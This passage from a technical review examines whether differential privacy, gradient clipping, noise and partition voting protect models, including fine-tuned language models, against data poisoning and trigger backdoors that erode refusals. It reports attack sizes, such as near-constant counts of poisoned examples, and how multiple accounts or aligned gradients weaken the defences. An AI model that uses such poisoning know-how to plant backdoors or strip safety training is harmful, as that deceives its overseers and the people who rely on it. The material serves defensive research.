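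When Ma and colleagues changed ten points in an artificial dataset of 317, with ε = 0.1, the average cost changed little. Under the theorem, ten changes at this ε could have cut a non-negative cost by up to 63%. The attacks grew stronger as the number of changed points rose from 20 to 100, and also when the number stayed at 100 and ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

The attacks also worked on real data. In a dataset of 310 orthopaedic patients, the attack aimed to make a model with ε = 0.1 classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. Under both training methods, it pushed the attacker's average loss below the level needed for that misclassification. In a dataset of 1,598 red wines, with ε = 1, changing the data for 100 wines (6.3%) moved the predicted quality of one very poor wine substantially toward a high score.

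In every experiment, the attacks achieved less than the theorem permits. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be because the theorem uses only the privacy guarantee and not the details of the particular learner, or because their attacks were not the strongest possible. Protection in practice can therefore be better than a weak guarantee implies, but we can't reliably estimate from these experiments how much better it would be for refusals. The linear models learned a simple task from scratch, whereas fine-tuning changes a large model that already has safety training and could lose its effects.

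### Which models the guarantee compares

The probability p₀ and the clean cost J(D) both describe models that went through the same private training on clean data. The guarantee doesn't compare the poisoned model with the model before fine-tuning or with one that had ordinary fine-tuning.

Dwork and Roth explain this choice with a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they would have risen just as much if the study had left out that smoker's record, so DP doesn't count this as a loss of privacy. The alternative is to compare what people know about the smoker before and after the study. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that this comparison would treat any general knowledge from the data, including the link between smoking and cancer, as a privacy violation.

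The combined effect of the whole dataset may be what weakens a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on benign data that erode refusals can therefore fully satisfy differential privacy and still produce an unsafe model.

In the non-private training that Cao and colleagues studied, general instruction data raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance far above 10% in every run. If private training behaved similarly, p₀ for a 10% threshold would be close to 1, and the guarantee would offer no protection. Raising the threshold to 70% would make p₀ smaller, but a model could then comply with half of the requests and still be below the threshold. In the same model's six runs on mathematics and medical questions, however, compliance stayed between 0.3% and 1.4%, so limiting the effect of one harmful example could be useful there.

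If an attacker supplies the whole dataset, there is no clean data to compare with. Removing one of ten harmful examples leaves nine, which would probably do almost as much damage. Comparing a model trained on all ten with one trained on no harmful data involves ten changes, and the differential privacy guarantee weakens quickly as the number of changes grows.

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, objected that Ma and colleagues had compared private models only with other private models, when someone deciding whether to use DP as a defence also needs a comparison with an ordinary model. Oprea and Jagielski trained classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and put five mislabelled copies of a test image into the training data. Private classifiers trained with objective perturbation typically had a higher error on that image than an ordinary classifier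 trained on the same data, and the gap widened as ε fell.

This result is consistent with the theorem, because a private model can do badly on an image whether or not the data contain the poison. Oprea and Jagielski's measure counts all error on the target image, including error from the privacy noise. That noise also lowered overall accuracy, from 100% without privacy to about 91% at ε = 0.5. Noise might similarly weaken a language model's refusals during clean training. That would raise p₀, and DP doesn't limit how high p₀ can be.

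### Finding out whether p₀ is small

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, prove the same kind of inequality for any set of "good outputs", and they stress that it is useful only when the algorithm already succeeds with very high probability. A provider would need an expensive experiment to show this for refusals. To be 95% confident that p₀, the probability that training on clean data produces an unsafe model, is below 0.001, the provider would need about 3,000 such training runs with no unsafe models. If it did only three runs and all were safe, p₀ could still be as high as 63% at the same confidence level.

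Results also vary from run to run. When Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, compliance with harmful requests differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In four of the 40 LoRA combinations, fine-tuning raised compliance by at least ten points with some seeds but not others. For those combinations, the chance of damage from benign data alone is probably not close to 0 or 1. If that chance were one in three, the guarantee at ε = 1 would allow one harmful example to raise it to about 75%.

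A provider could lower the chance of releasing an unsafe model by training several and keeping the one that refuses most reliably. Georgiev and Hopkins warn that repeating a private algorithm leaks more private information, since the ε values of the separate runs add up. The leak matters less to a provider who wants only safety. If each run has at most a 0.0027 chance of producing an unsafe model, the chance that two independent runs both do so is at most about 7 in a million. But the provider can select only for behaviour that the test measures, so selection gives no such protection against unsafe behaviour that appears only with a hidden trigger.

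The guarantee may be more useful against a hidden trigger than against a general loss of refusals, which benign data alone often cause. Clean data are very unlikely to make a model drop its refusals at one particular phrase chosen by an attacker, so p₀ is probably tiny for a hidden trigger, though nobody can measure it directly.

### One trained model

Even a strong guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to any particular model it produces. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, each with one harmful example, and p₀ = 0.001 and ε = 1 for all of them. On average, at most about 27 of the models will be unsafe, compared with ten if the data had been clean. The guarantee doesn't identify those models, so the provider still has to test each one.

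The guarantee also holds only if the attacker does not know the noise in advance, which Ma and colleagues assumed. If a provider used the same published random seed for every job, an attacker could simulate the training beforehand and search for an example that works with that noise.

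## How the guarantee weakens as harmful examples multiply

A differential privacy guarantee for one example also covers k examples together, but the limit on their combined influence loosens exponentially as k grows. At ε = 1, seven harmful examples can be enough to loosen the limit until it rules nothing out. Qi and colleagues removed refusals with ten examples, and Bowen and colleagues used at least 25, so attacks of a realistic size may be too large for the guarantee to cover.

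### Group privacy

Suppose an attacker adds k harmful examples to a clean dataset. As in the proof by Ma, Zhu and Hsu, the ordinary guarantee applies to each addition in turn. Every addition multiplies the limit on the probability of an unsafe model by e^ε and then adds δ. If p₀ is the probability after private training on the clean data and pₖ the probability with all k harmful examples, then

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} p_0 + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

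This rule is called group privacy. For k examples, ε becomes kε and δ becomes δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The new δ is larger than kδ because each added example also multiplies the δ accumulated from earlier ones by e^ε. Jagielski and colleagues cite group privacy as the guarantee that covers poisoning with several examples.

With the earlier values of p₀ = 0.001, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit rises like this:

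| Harmful examples | Limit on the probability of an unsafe model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 0.0074 |
| 3 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 1.10, so no limit at all |

Where a replaced example counts as two changes, three replacements raise the limit to 0.41, and four remove it.

A limit above 1 means the guarantee can't rule out that seven harmful examples will break the model, not that they will. At p₀ = 0.001, the guarantee rules something out only if kε is below about 6.9. This requires an ε below 0.28 for 25 harmful examples and below 0.07 for 100. If a provider achieved ε = 0.1, the limit would be 0.013 for 25 harmful examples and 0.16 for 50.

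### Signal and noise in DP-SGD

DP-SGD loses its protection as harmful examples multiply because the effects of examples that train the same behaviour add up, while the noise partly cancels out. The group formula doesn't explain this, since it holds for every algorithm with the same ε and δ.

Suppose that k harmful examples all have gradients of the full clipped length C, pointing in one fixed direction toward compliance. Let q be the sampling rate, the probability that a given example enters a given batch. On average, kq harmful examples take part in each step, so over T steps they contribute a total push of kqTC. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC per step, which grows to σC√T over T steps. Dividing the push by the noise gives

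$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{kqTC}{\sigma C\sqrt{T}} = \frac{kq\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

The clipping limit C cancels, and so does the learning rate, which scales the push and the noise equally. Take q = 0.01, T = 300 and σ = 1, so that each example appears about three times:

| Harmful examples | Signal / noise | Highest probability of an unsafe model if p₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.0018 |
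| 10 | 1.7 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 17 | almost 1 |

One harmful example moves the model much less than the noise does. Ten move it somewhat more than the noise, and 100 move it so far that the noise hardly matters. To match the effect of 100 examples, the provider would need about 17 times as much noise.

The last column treats the whole run as one draw of normally distributed noise. The harmful examples shift this noise by r standard deviations, where r is the signal-to-noise ratio. This shift can raise the probability of an outcome from p₀ to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + r), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

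This simplified calculation assumes plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, and harmful gradients that keep their full length and direction as the model learns. If the gradients pointed in unrelated directions, 100 of them would have a typical combined length of only 10C, and the ratio would be 1.7 instead of 17. The calculation also uses the average number of harmful examples per batch. The actual number varies, which makes the true worst case somewhat higher than the figures in the last column, especially when σ is as low as 1.

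The ratio also doesn't show whether the model will stop refusing, which depends on how far the parameters must move before refusals fail and on what the model learns from the benign examples in the meantime.

### Exact accounting for groups

The group formula can be much too pessimistic because it ignores how DP-SGD works. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) calculates the guarantee for a group directly. The number of the group's examples in each batch follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. In the worst case, all their clipped gradients have the maximum length and point the same way, as in the calculation above. Ganesh showed that a training problem with this property exists, so the result can't be improved without adding assumptions or changing what the attacker is assumed to see.

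Ganesh compared the two methods on a run of 2,000 steps with q = 0.01 and a target δ of 10⁻⁶. The generic conversion requires a far smaller δ for one example to reach 10⁻⁶ for the group, and a smaller δ means a larger ε. As k grew, the generic ε rose exponentially. For σ = 1, TensorFlow Privacy, a widely used software library, returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. The exact ε stayed close to k times the ε for one example, even when it reached about 50.

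*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) considers groups of 16 examples, with σ = 5, a sampling rate of 0.001, and a privacy budget of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Within this budget, a provider could run fewer than 100 steps of DP-SGD under the generic conversion, but more than 1,000 under the paper's exact analysis.

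Still, exact accounting mostly removes a calculation error. The guarantee continues to weaken as harmful examples are added, since ten examples have about ten times the ε of one. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (2022) reports slower growth, with the square root of the group's size, for the versions of DP-SGD it analyses, so the way a program forms its batches may matter.

Ganesh's calculation also assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step. An attacker who only wants the finished model to comply doesn't need the intermediate versions, so a guarantee for the final model alone might be stronger. Ganesh conjectures that the improvement would be marginal or zero for neural networks in general.

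### Certificates from voting models

Group privacy limits the probability of a bad training run. A certificate is stronger because it guarantees that changing up to k training examples cannot alter a stated outcome, such as the label a system gives to one particular image. Researchers usually obtain a certificate by training many models and taking a vote over their outputs.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on the label. A changed example can affect only the model whose part contains it. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. If the lead is at least 2k + 1 votes, k changed examples can't overturn it. The argument needs no clipping, noise or ε, and it holds even if a single bad example completely corrupts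 the model that trains on it.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they certified the same share against only nine. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a reason for such differences. It conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a test case right, no method with N training examples can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. Harder tasks need more examples per model, so they leave fewer models to vote. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

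DP-SGD can also produce certificates. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, proceed as follows:

1. Train many models with DP-SGD on the same data, with fresh noise and fresh batches each time.
2. Count how often the models give each label to a test image, and allow for sampling error.
3. Use the exact group guarantee to find how far k added or removed training examples could shift these shares.
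4. Certify the label if it would still lead in the worst case.

The "primal" and "dual" in the title are two equivalent ways of describing privacy. One measures how well an observer could tell from the trained model which of two datasets produced it. The other gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, a form that computers can easily combine over thousands of training steps. Saxena and colleagues also treat each mix of additions and removals separately, because a single guarantee for all mixes would be weaker.

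They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and that the certificate covers for a given k. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their analysis gave higher certified accuracy than an earlier method that also used differential privacy. They also found that the earlier method wrongly assumed that a group of examples could shift the sum of gradients no more than a single example can.

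Saxena and colleagues compared their DP-SGD certificates with partition voting, using 100 parts for CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they trained DP-SGD with σ = 3 and batches of 128 from 50,000 images for eight epochs. A rough calculation from these settings gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.048 per changed image. They report that DP-SGD behaves almost like a single addition of normal noise at such settings, so the simple formula should be fairly accurate. If 99% of the private models agree on a label, the certificate covers about 48 changed images, the same number that partition voting covers when 100 models vote 99 to 1.

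The two methods need different amounts of computation to reach that number, and they lose accuracy for different reasons. Each model in the partition vote trains on only about 500 images, which limits its accuracy, but all 100 together process no more images per epoch than one ordinary model. Each private model can learn from all 50,000 images, but the noise reduces its accuracy, and a vote among private models needs many complete training runs. Even if all 1,000 private models in a vote agreed, we could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true agreement is above 99.3%. That would raise the certificate from 48 changed images to about 51.

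Newer methods still have this drawback. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 on random subsets of the data, with noise added to the images. On the easy task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, they certified more than 45% of test images against a backdoor in 2% of the training images, provided the attacker altered each image only slightly.

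### Certificates for language models

A DP-SGD certificate for refusals would require many private fine-tuning runs of the same language model, perhaps 1,000 or more, and a vote among the results. Saxena and colleagues experimented on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, which is hundreds of times smaller than the language models in most studies of lost refusals. A classifier also chooses from a short list of labels, whereas a language model can comply with a harmful request in many wordings.

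In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) scaled partition voting up to a one-billion-parameter language model. They divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each part with LoRA. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a different valid tool. The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, up from 40% for the original model. Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

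Ghitu and Wicker's second experiment is closer to refusals. They trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on pairs of answers from Anthropic, one helpful but possibly unsafe, the other harmless. They used 20 parts and tested whether an attacker could force the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the unsafe answer. With five changed training pairs, they could rule this out for at least 95% of test prompts in all three model families. With nine, the share fell to between 26% and 55%.

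Such a certificate covers particular tokens, so it doesn't rule out a harmful answer that begins differently. It also guarantees only that the attacker can't change the vote. If benign data weaken refusals in most of the models, they may vote to comply even without an attacker, and the certificate would then apply to the harmful answer.

The same voting method also reduced the success of attacks that its certificates didn't cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen company or person, an attack that didn't target refusals. For one model and target, voting cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

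### Limits per contributor

One person can supply many training examples, so a provider may prefer to limit each contributor's influence rather than each example's. User-level differential privacy does this by redefining neighbouring datasets as those that differ only in one user's examples, however many that user supplied.

Federated learning makes such a limit easy to apply. In this method, each user's device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the parameters. The server clips each user's whole update to length C, adds up the updates and adds noise. A dishonest user can send any update, including one that no real data would produce, but clipping still limits its length.

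Suppose 200 users contribute 50 examples each, and one user contributes only harmful examples. With the earlier values of q, T and σ, per-example clipping gives this user's examples a combined signal-to-noise ratio of up to 8.7. If the provider samples and clips users instead, the ratio is 0.17, the same as for a single example under per-example clipping.

The stronger limit also makes training harder. At a sampling rate of 1%, an average batch contains either 100 examples, whose clipped gradients can add up to a length of 100C, or two users, whose clipped updates can add up to only 2C. The noise is the same in both cases, so with user-level limits it is 50 times larger relative to the largest possible contribution from the data. User-level limits are therefore more practical with millions of users than with a few hundred.

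They also fail when one party controls many accounts. In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), Xie, Long and colleagues derive certificates against dishonest users from the same group formula, where k is the number of users. So at ε = 1 per user, seven accounts are enough to leave the refusal example with no guarantee. An attacker with ten of the 200 accounts would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.7, no matter how few examples each account submitted.

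The protection therefore works better where accounts are hard to get, as it does against fake ratings, for example among hospitals or companies that have signed contracts.

### Attacks that need a nearly constant number of examples

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that diluting harmful examples in a larger dataset does very little to protect a model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

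The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of their data was 0.00016%, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The attack was still about equally effective.

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with compliant answers. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little as the number of clean examples varied between 1,000 and 100,000. The model still refused most harmful requests without the trigger, so this was a backdoor rather than a general loss of refusals.

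The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. In one test, the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed grew slightly with the size of the dataset. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the Llama results implies that 80% success takes about 30 in a dataset of 1,000 examples and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

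The order of the examples mattered more. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. Dilution may fail because harmless examples spread throughout the run teach the model nothing about the trigger, so they rarely counteract the backdoor as it forms.

### What a fixed count means as datasets grow

The group privacy limit depends on the number of harmful examples, not their share of the data. At a fixed ε, the limit for 50 harmful examples is the same in a dataset of 1,000 as in one of 100,000. If p₀ = 0.001, the provider needs an ε below about 0.14 in both cases to keep the limit below a probability of 1.

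A hidden trigger's tiny p₀ does not guarantee a useful limit. With δ = 10⁻⁵, k = 50 and ε = 0.2, the δ term alone is 0.99, so the limit is almost useless even if p₀ is zero. Protection against many examples therefore requires a very small δ as well as a small ε.

A larger dataset does make a small ε easier to reach. With N examples, an average batch size of B and E epochs, the sampling rate is B/N and the number of steps is EN/B. The signal-to-noise ratio then becomes

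$$\frac{k}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{BE}{N}}$$

Souly and colleagues used a batch size of 32 and one epoch for Llama. If a provider used DP-SGD with σ = 1 at those settings, 50 harmful examples would have these ratios:

| Dataset size | Signal / noise | Highest probability of an unsafe model if p₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.9 | almost 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 0.014 |

The total influence of the 50 examples stays the same, because each still appears about once. The noise accumulates over more steps, but the benign examples also contribute more in total, so the model can learn the customer's task despite the extra noise. Under these assumptions, a large dataset would help protect the model's safety behaviour with DP-SGD, although it did not with ordinary fine-tuning.

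This benefit requires the provider to keep the batch size fixed. If the batch grows in proportion to the dataset, q and T stay the same, so the ratio does too, but training becomes more accurate because the noise is smaller relative to each batch. A provider with more data can therefore choose more protection, better accuracy, or some of each.

The guarantee also depends on the number of harmful examples staying fixed as the dataset grows. If they make up a constant 1% of the data, their ratio at these settings rises from 1.8 in a dataset of 1,000 to 18 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues point out that larger datasets give attackers more places to insert material, so the number of harmful examples may grow even when an attack doesn't require more.

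Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate in the German-language test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 1,000 training examples. Reducing it to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, so an attacker could make up for updates 16 times smaller with 4.5 times as many examples. The study didn't test clipping or differential privacy, which might also raise the number of examples an attacker needs.

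## Clipping, noise and privacy compared in poisoning tests on small models

Much of the early evidence that per-example limits can weaken poisoning attacks comes from tests on small classifiers between 2020 and 2023. DP-SGD could protect a model through its clipping limit, its noise, or the formal privacy guarantee they provide together. In these tests, clipping alone often stopped a single poisoned example. Stopping several usually required noise or a very tight clipping limit, and either could reduce accuracy. The formal guarantee was mostly too weak to explain the results.

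None of the tests measured refusals. The attacks made a classifier mislabel one chosen item, mislabel anything that contained a trigger, or lose accuracy in general.

### How poison gradients differ from clean ones

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) looked for a feature common to all poisoning attacks. They trained small classifiers on pictures of clothing, including 100 pictures of dresses overlaid with coats but still labelled as dresses. The gradients of these poisons were longer than those of clean pictures and pointed partly in the opposite direction. The difference in length was larger when the classifier had already learned the clean pictures, because their gradients were short by then. Harmful examples may stand out in the same way at the start of fine-tuning, since a safety-trained model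 has already learned to refuse.

A backdoor was less noticeable. Hong and colleagues added a white square to 1% of the pictures and labelled those pictures as coats. The poison gradients stood out in the early epochs, but the difference shrank as the classifier learned the trigger. Clipping probably weakens such poisons mainly near the start of training.

Hong and colleagues proposed DP-SGD as a way to reduce both differences. A survey from the same year, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), repeats their explanation that clipping limits the length of the gradients and noise reduces the differences in direction. The claim about direction is doubtful because DP-SGD's noise averages out to zero, so it doesn't turn a poison's gradient toward the clean ones. The noise adds random movement that can drown out the poison's effect.

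### One poison and several poisons

In Hong and colleagues' main attack, the aim was to make a classifier mislabel one chosen target while it treated other items normally. They trained each model on clean data for 100 epochs, then for another 50 with the poisons added. An attack succeeded if the model mislabelled the target after any of those 50 epochs. These are the results for logistic regression on 10,000 shoppers' purchase records:

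| Attack and defence | Attack success rate | Average poisons needed | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poison, no defence | 46.58% | 1 | – |
| One poison, C = 0.1 | 9.33% | 1 | under 10% |
| Several poisons, C = 8 | over 94% | 1.08 | – |
| Several poisons, C = 0.1 | over 94% | 5.43 | 1.1% |
| Several poisons, C = 4 and σ = 0.4 | 7.14% | 27.5 | 74.8% |

Clipping prevented about four fifths of the successful one-poison attacks. It worked even better for a small neural network trained on clothing pictures, where clipping at C = 1 reduced the attack success rate to 1.33% and accuracy by 4%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, clipping at C = 0.1 only reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, and the network lost almost half its accuracy. A setting that included noise also reached 21%, but lost only 15% of the accuracy.

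When the attacker could use several poisons, no clipping limit lowered the success rate. Pushes in the same direction still add up after clipping, so five clipped poisons can push as hard as one unclipped poison that exceeds the limit C five times over. Hong and colleagues attribute their result to several poisons landing in the same batch, but the poisons don't have to share a batch, because their pushes can also accumulate from one step to the next. With five poisons among 10,000 records and random batches of 100, most batches would contain no poison.

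Lowering the clipping limit C by a factor of 80 raised the number of poisoned examples needed only about fivefold. One reason may be that such a tight limit also shrinks the clean gradients that would otherwise counteract the poisoning.

Noise stopped most attacks that used several poisoned examples, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues point out that gradients get shorter as a model learns, while DP-SGD's noise stays the same size. They suggest scaling the noise to the recent length of the gradients, though this would give up the privacy guarantee.

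One of their experiments is closer to fine-tuning a finished model. They took an ordinary logistic regression model and used DP-SGD only when they retrained it on poisoned data, with a loose clipping limit (C = 4) and very little noise (σ = 0.01). This gave partial protection, even against several poisons. One-poison attacks succeeded on 13 of 73 targets instead of 34. With several poisons, the attacker succeeded on 45 targets instead of all 73, and needed 2.47 poisons on average instead of 1.79.

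### Comparing private models with ordinary ones

Oprea and Jagielski proposed two measures that compare a defended model with an ordinary one. The first, vulnerability, concerns the item that the attacker targets:

$$V = \frac{L(\text{defended, poisoned}) - L(\text{ordinary, clean})}{L(\text{ordinary, poisoned}) - L(\text{ordinary, clean})}$$

L is the average loss on the target. The first word in each bracket gives the training method, and the second gives the data. A perfect defence scores 0, and one that makes no difference scores 1. A score above 1 means the defended model does worse on the target than an ordinary model trained on the same poisoned data.

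The second measure, friendly fire, is the damage that a defence does to other items, or to any item when there is no attack:

$$\text{FF} = \Pr\left[\,\ell_{\text{defended}} - \ell_{\text{ordinary}} > T\,\right]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one item, and T is the smallest increase in loss that counts as damage. In a language model, friendly fire would include harmful requests that the model refuses after ordinary fine-tuning but answers after private fine-tuning on the same clean data.

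Oprea and Jagielski tested objective perturbation, which doesn't clip gradients, and clipped gradient descent without noise against their attack on handwritten 3s and 5s. The attack used five mislabelled copies of the target.

| Training method | Accuracy | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation, ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 |
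| Clipping alone, C = 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 |
| Clipping alone, C = 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 |
| Clipping alone, C = 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 |
| Clipping alone, C = 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 |

Objective perturbation scored well above 1 at every ε and caused more friendly fire than clipping. At ε = 1, the median image had a 28% chance of a loss at least 0.1 higher than under ordinary training. With clipping alone, the median chance of even a 0.01 increase was 3% at C = 0.4 and zero at the three lower limits.

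The vulnerability scores are very high partly because the attack was weak. Five copies among thousands of images had little effect on the ordinary model, so the denominator of V was small. Privacy noise also reduced accuracy most on the images that were easiest to poison, with a correlation of −0.83 between the error from poisoning and the private models' accuracy.

Clipping alone beat ordinary training for 9 of the 20 target images (45%) at C = 0.1, 12 (60%) at C = 0.2 and 10 (50%) at C = 0.4. It made things worse for roughly half the targets. With so few targets, the differences could easily be chance.

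These results don't contradict the earlier finding by Ma, Zhu and Hsu that poisoning changes private models little. Suppose the loss on a target is 0.1 after ordinary training on clean data and 0.5 after ordinary training on poisoned data, and the corresponding losses after private training are 2.0 and 2.1. Poisoning raises the private model's loss by 0.1 and the ordinary model's by 0.4, so the private model looks more robust. But its vulnerability is (2.1 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 5, because privacy noise had already raised its loss on the target, even without poisoning.

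Oprea and Jagielski concluded that DP-SGD's earlier successes probably came from clipping. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they didn't vary DP-SGD's noise while keeping the clipping limit fixed. They also mention a federated learning experiment in which noise added protection beyond that from clipping.

### Backdoors in text and images

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, tested clipping and noise both separately and together. They planted a trigger phrase in the training data of three kinds of text classifier. The largest was BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters. In one test, BERT learned to sort film reviews into positive and negative from 25,000 examples, to which they added 100 poisons:

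| Training | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No effective defence | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Clipping alone, C = 10⁻⁴ | 87.4% | 50.1% |
| Clipping alone, C = 10⁻⁵ | 84.8% | −0.9% |
| Noise alone, σ = 0.005 | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Noise alone, σ = 0.01 | 86.4% | 4.3% |
| Both, C = 10⁻⁴ and σ = 0.005 | 86.8% | 33.9% |

The attack success rate here is the extra share of negative reviews that BERT labels positive when the trigger is present, so it can fall slightly below zero. The noise-only runs probably still used a loose clipping limit of C = 1, since their results with noise set to zero match those for clipping at that limit.

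Xu and colleagues concluded that clipping and noise work better together, because the combination beat either one alone at the same setting. But noise alone at σ = 0.01 did far better than this combination, with nearly the same accuracy. The case for combining them is stronger in a test on short questions with 25 poisons. Clipping alone left the attack success rate at 95%, noise alone at 80%, and the two together at 31%. Accuracy was about 87% both for noise alone and for the combination. The questions averaged only 11 words, so the trigger made up a large part of each poisoned text.

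The clipping limits that worked on the film reviews were extremely small, and in plain gradient descent such limits act much like a lower learning rate. At C = 10⁻⁶, the classifiers trained for an average of 28.7 epochs, compared with 8.9 in ordinary training. Xu and colleagues didn't compare clipping with ordinary training at a very low learning rate, so some of the protection may have come from slower learning in general.

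Noise also made the larger difference in a 2026 test of memorization. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that clipping delayed the extraction of planted text in only some models, while DP-SGD at ε = 5 prevented it in all four.

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested DP-SGD on image backdoors. For CIFAR-10, they took an existing image model and trained only a new classifier on top of it. They added a small patch to half the images of one class (about 2,500) and relabelled them as another class. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 98.1% and the accuracy on clean images was 91.24%.

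More noise lowered both figures, and the optimizer affected how much accuracy fell. A tighter clipping limit (a smaller C) didn't always help. With heavy noise and a low learning rate, the backdoor survived at small values of C. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the model could barely learn the ordinary images under those conditions but still learned the patch, which looked the same every time. If harmful fine-tuning examples repeat one simple lesson, strong limits may likewise slow the learning of varied, useful material more than they slow the learning of that lesson.

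At ε = 1, DP-SGD blocked the attack almost completely when the patch was on at most 10% of the class, but the attack succeeded more often as that share grew. At ε = 2 and a 10% share, accuracy was 88.67% and the attack success rate was at most 1%. The 98.1% success rate without a defence came from five times as many poisoned images, so the whole difference can't be credited to DP-SGD.

### Numerous or well-aligned poisons

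Hong and colleagues also tried to lower a classifier's overall accuracy by adding up to 40% as many poisoned pictures as clean ones. When the poisons were randomly mislabelled pictures, clipping at C = 4 reduced the drop in accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Against a stronger attack, neither noise nor clipping at 4 or 8 helped, and clipping at C = 2 increased the drop from 17.8% to 21.7%.

The stronger attack consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat picture and 350 dress pictures of two types. The classifier fitted these repeated points first and adjusted only slightly to the clean data afterwards. Hong and colleagues call such data unrealistic. Harmful fine-tuning examples vary more in wording, but they can still all teach the model to comply, and an attacker who supplies a large share of the dataset can include many of them.

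Some attacks depend more on the direction of the poison gradients than on their length. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) subtly changed correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient pushed a classifier to mislabel a chosen picture. They found that matching only the direction of the gradient that would cause this error worked better than matching both its direction and length. Per-example clipping doesn't change each gradient's direction, so it may do little against such an attack.

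With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time without a defence. Adding enough noise during training to get the success rate below 15% reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and an attacker who anticipated the noise could weaken the defence further. The experiment clipped each batch's average gradient at a fixed limit, whereas DP-SGD clips each example's gradient, so it wasn't a full test of DP-SGD and doesn't show what per-example clipping would have added.

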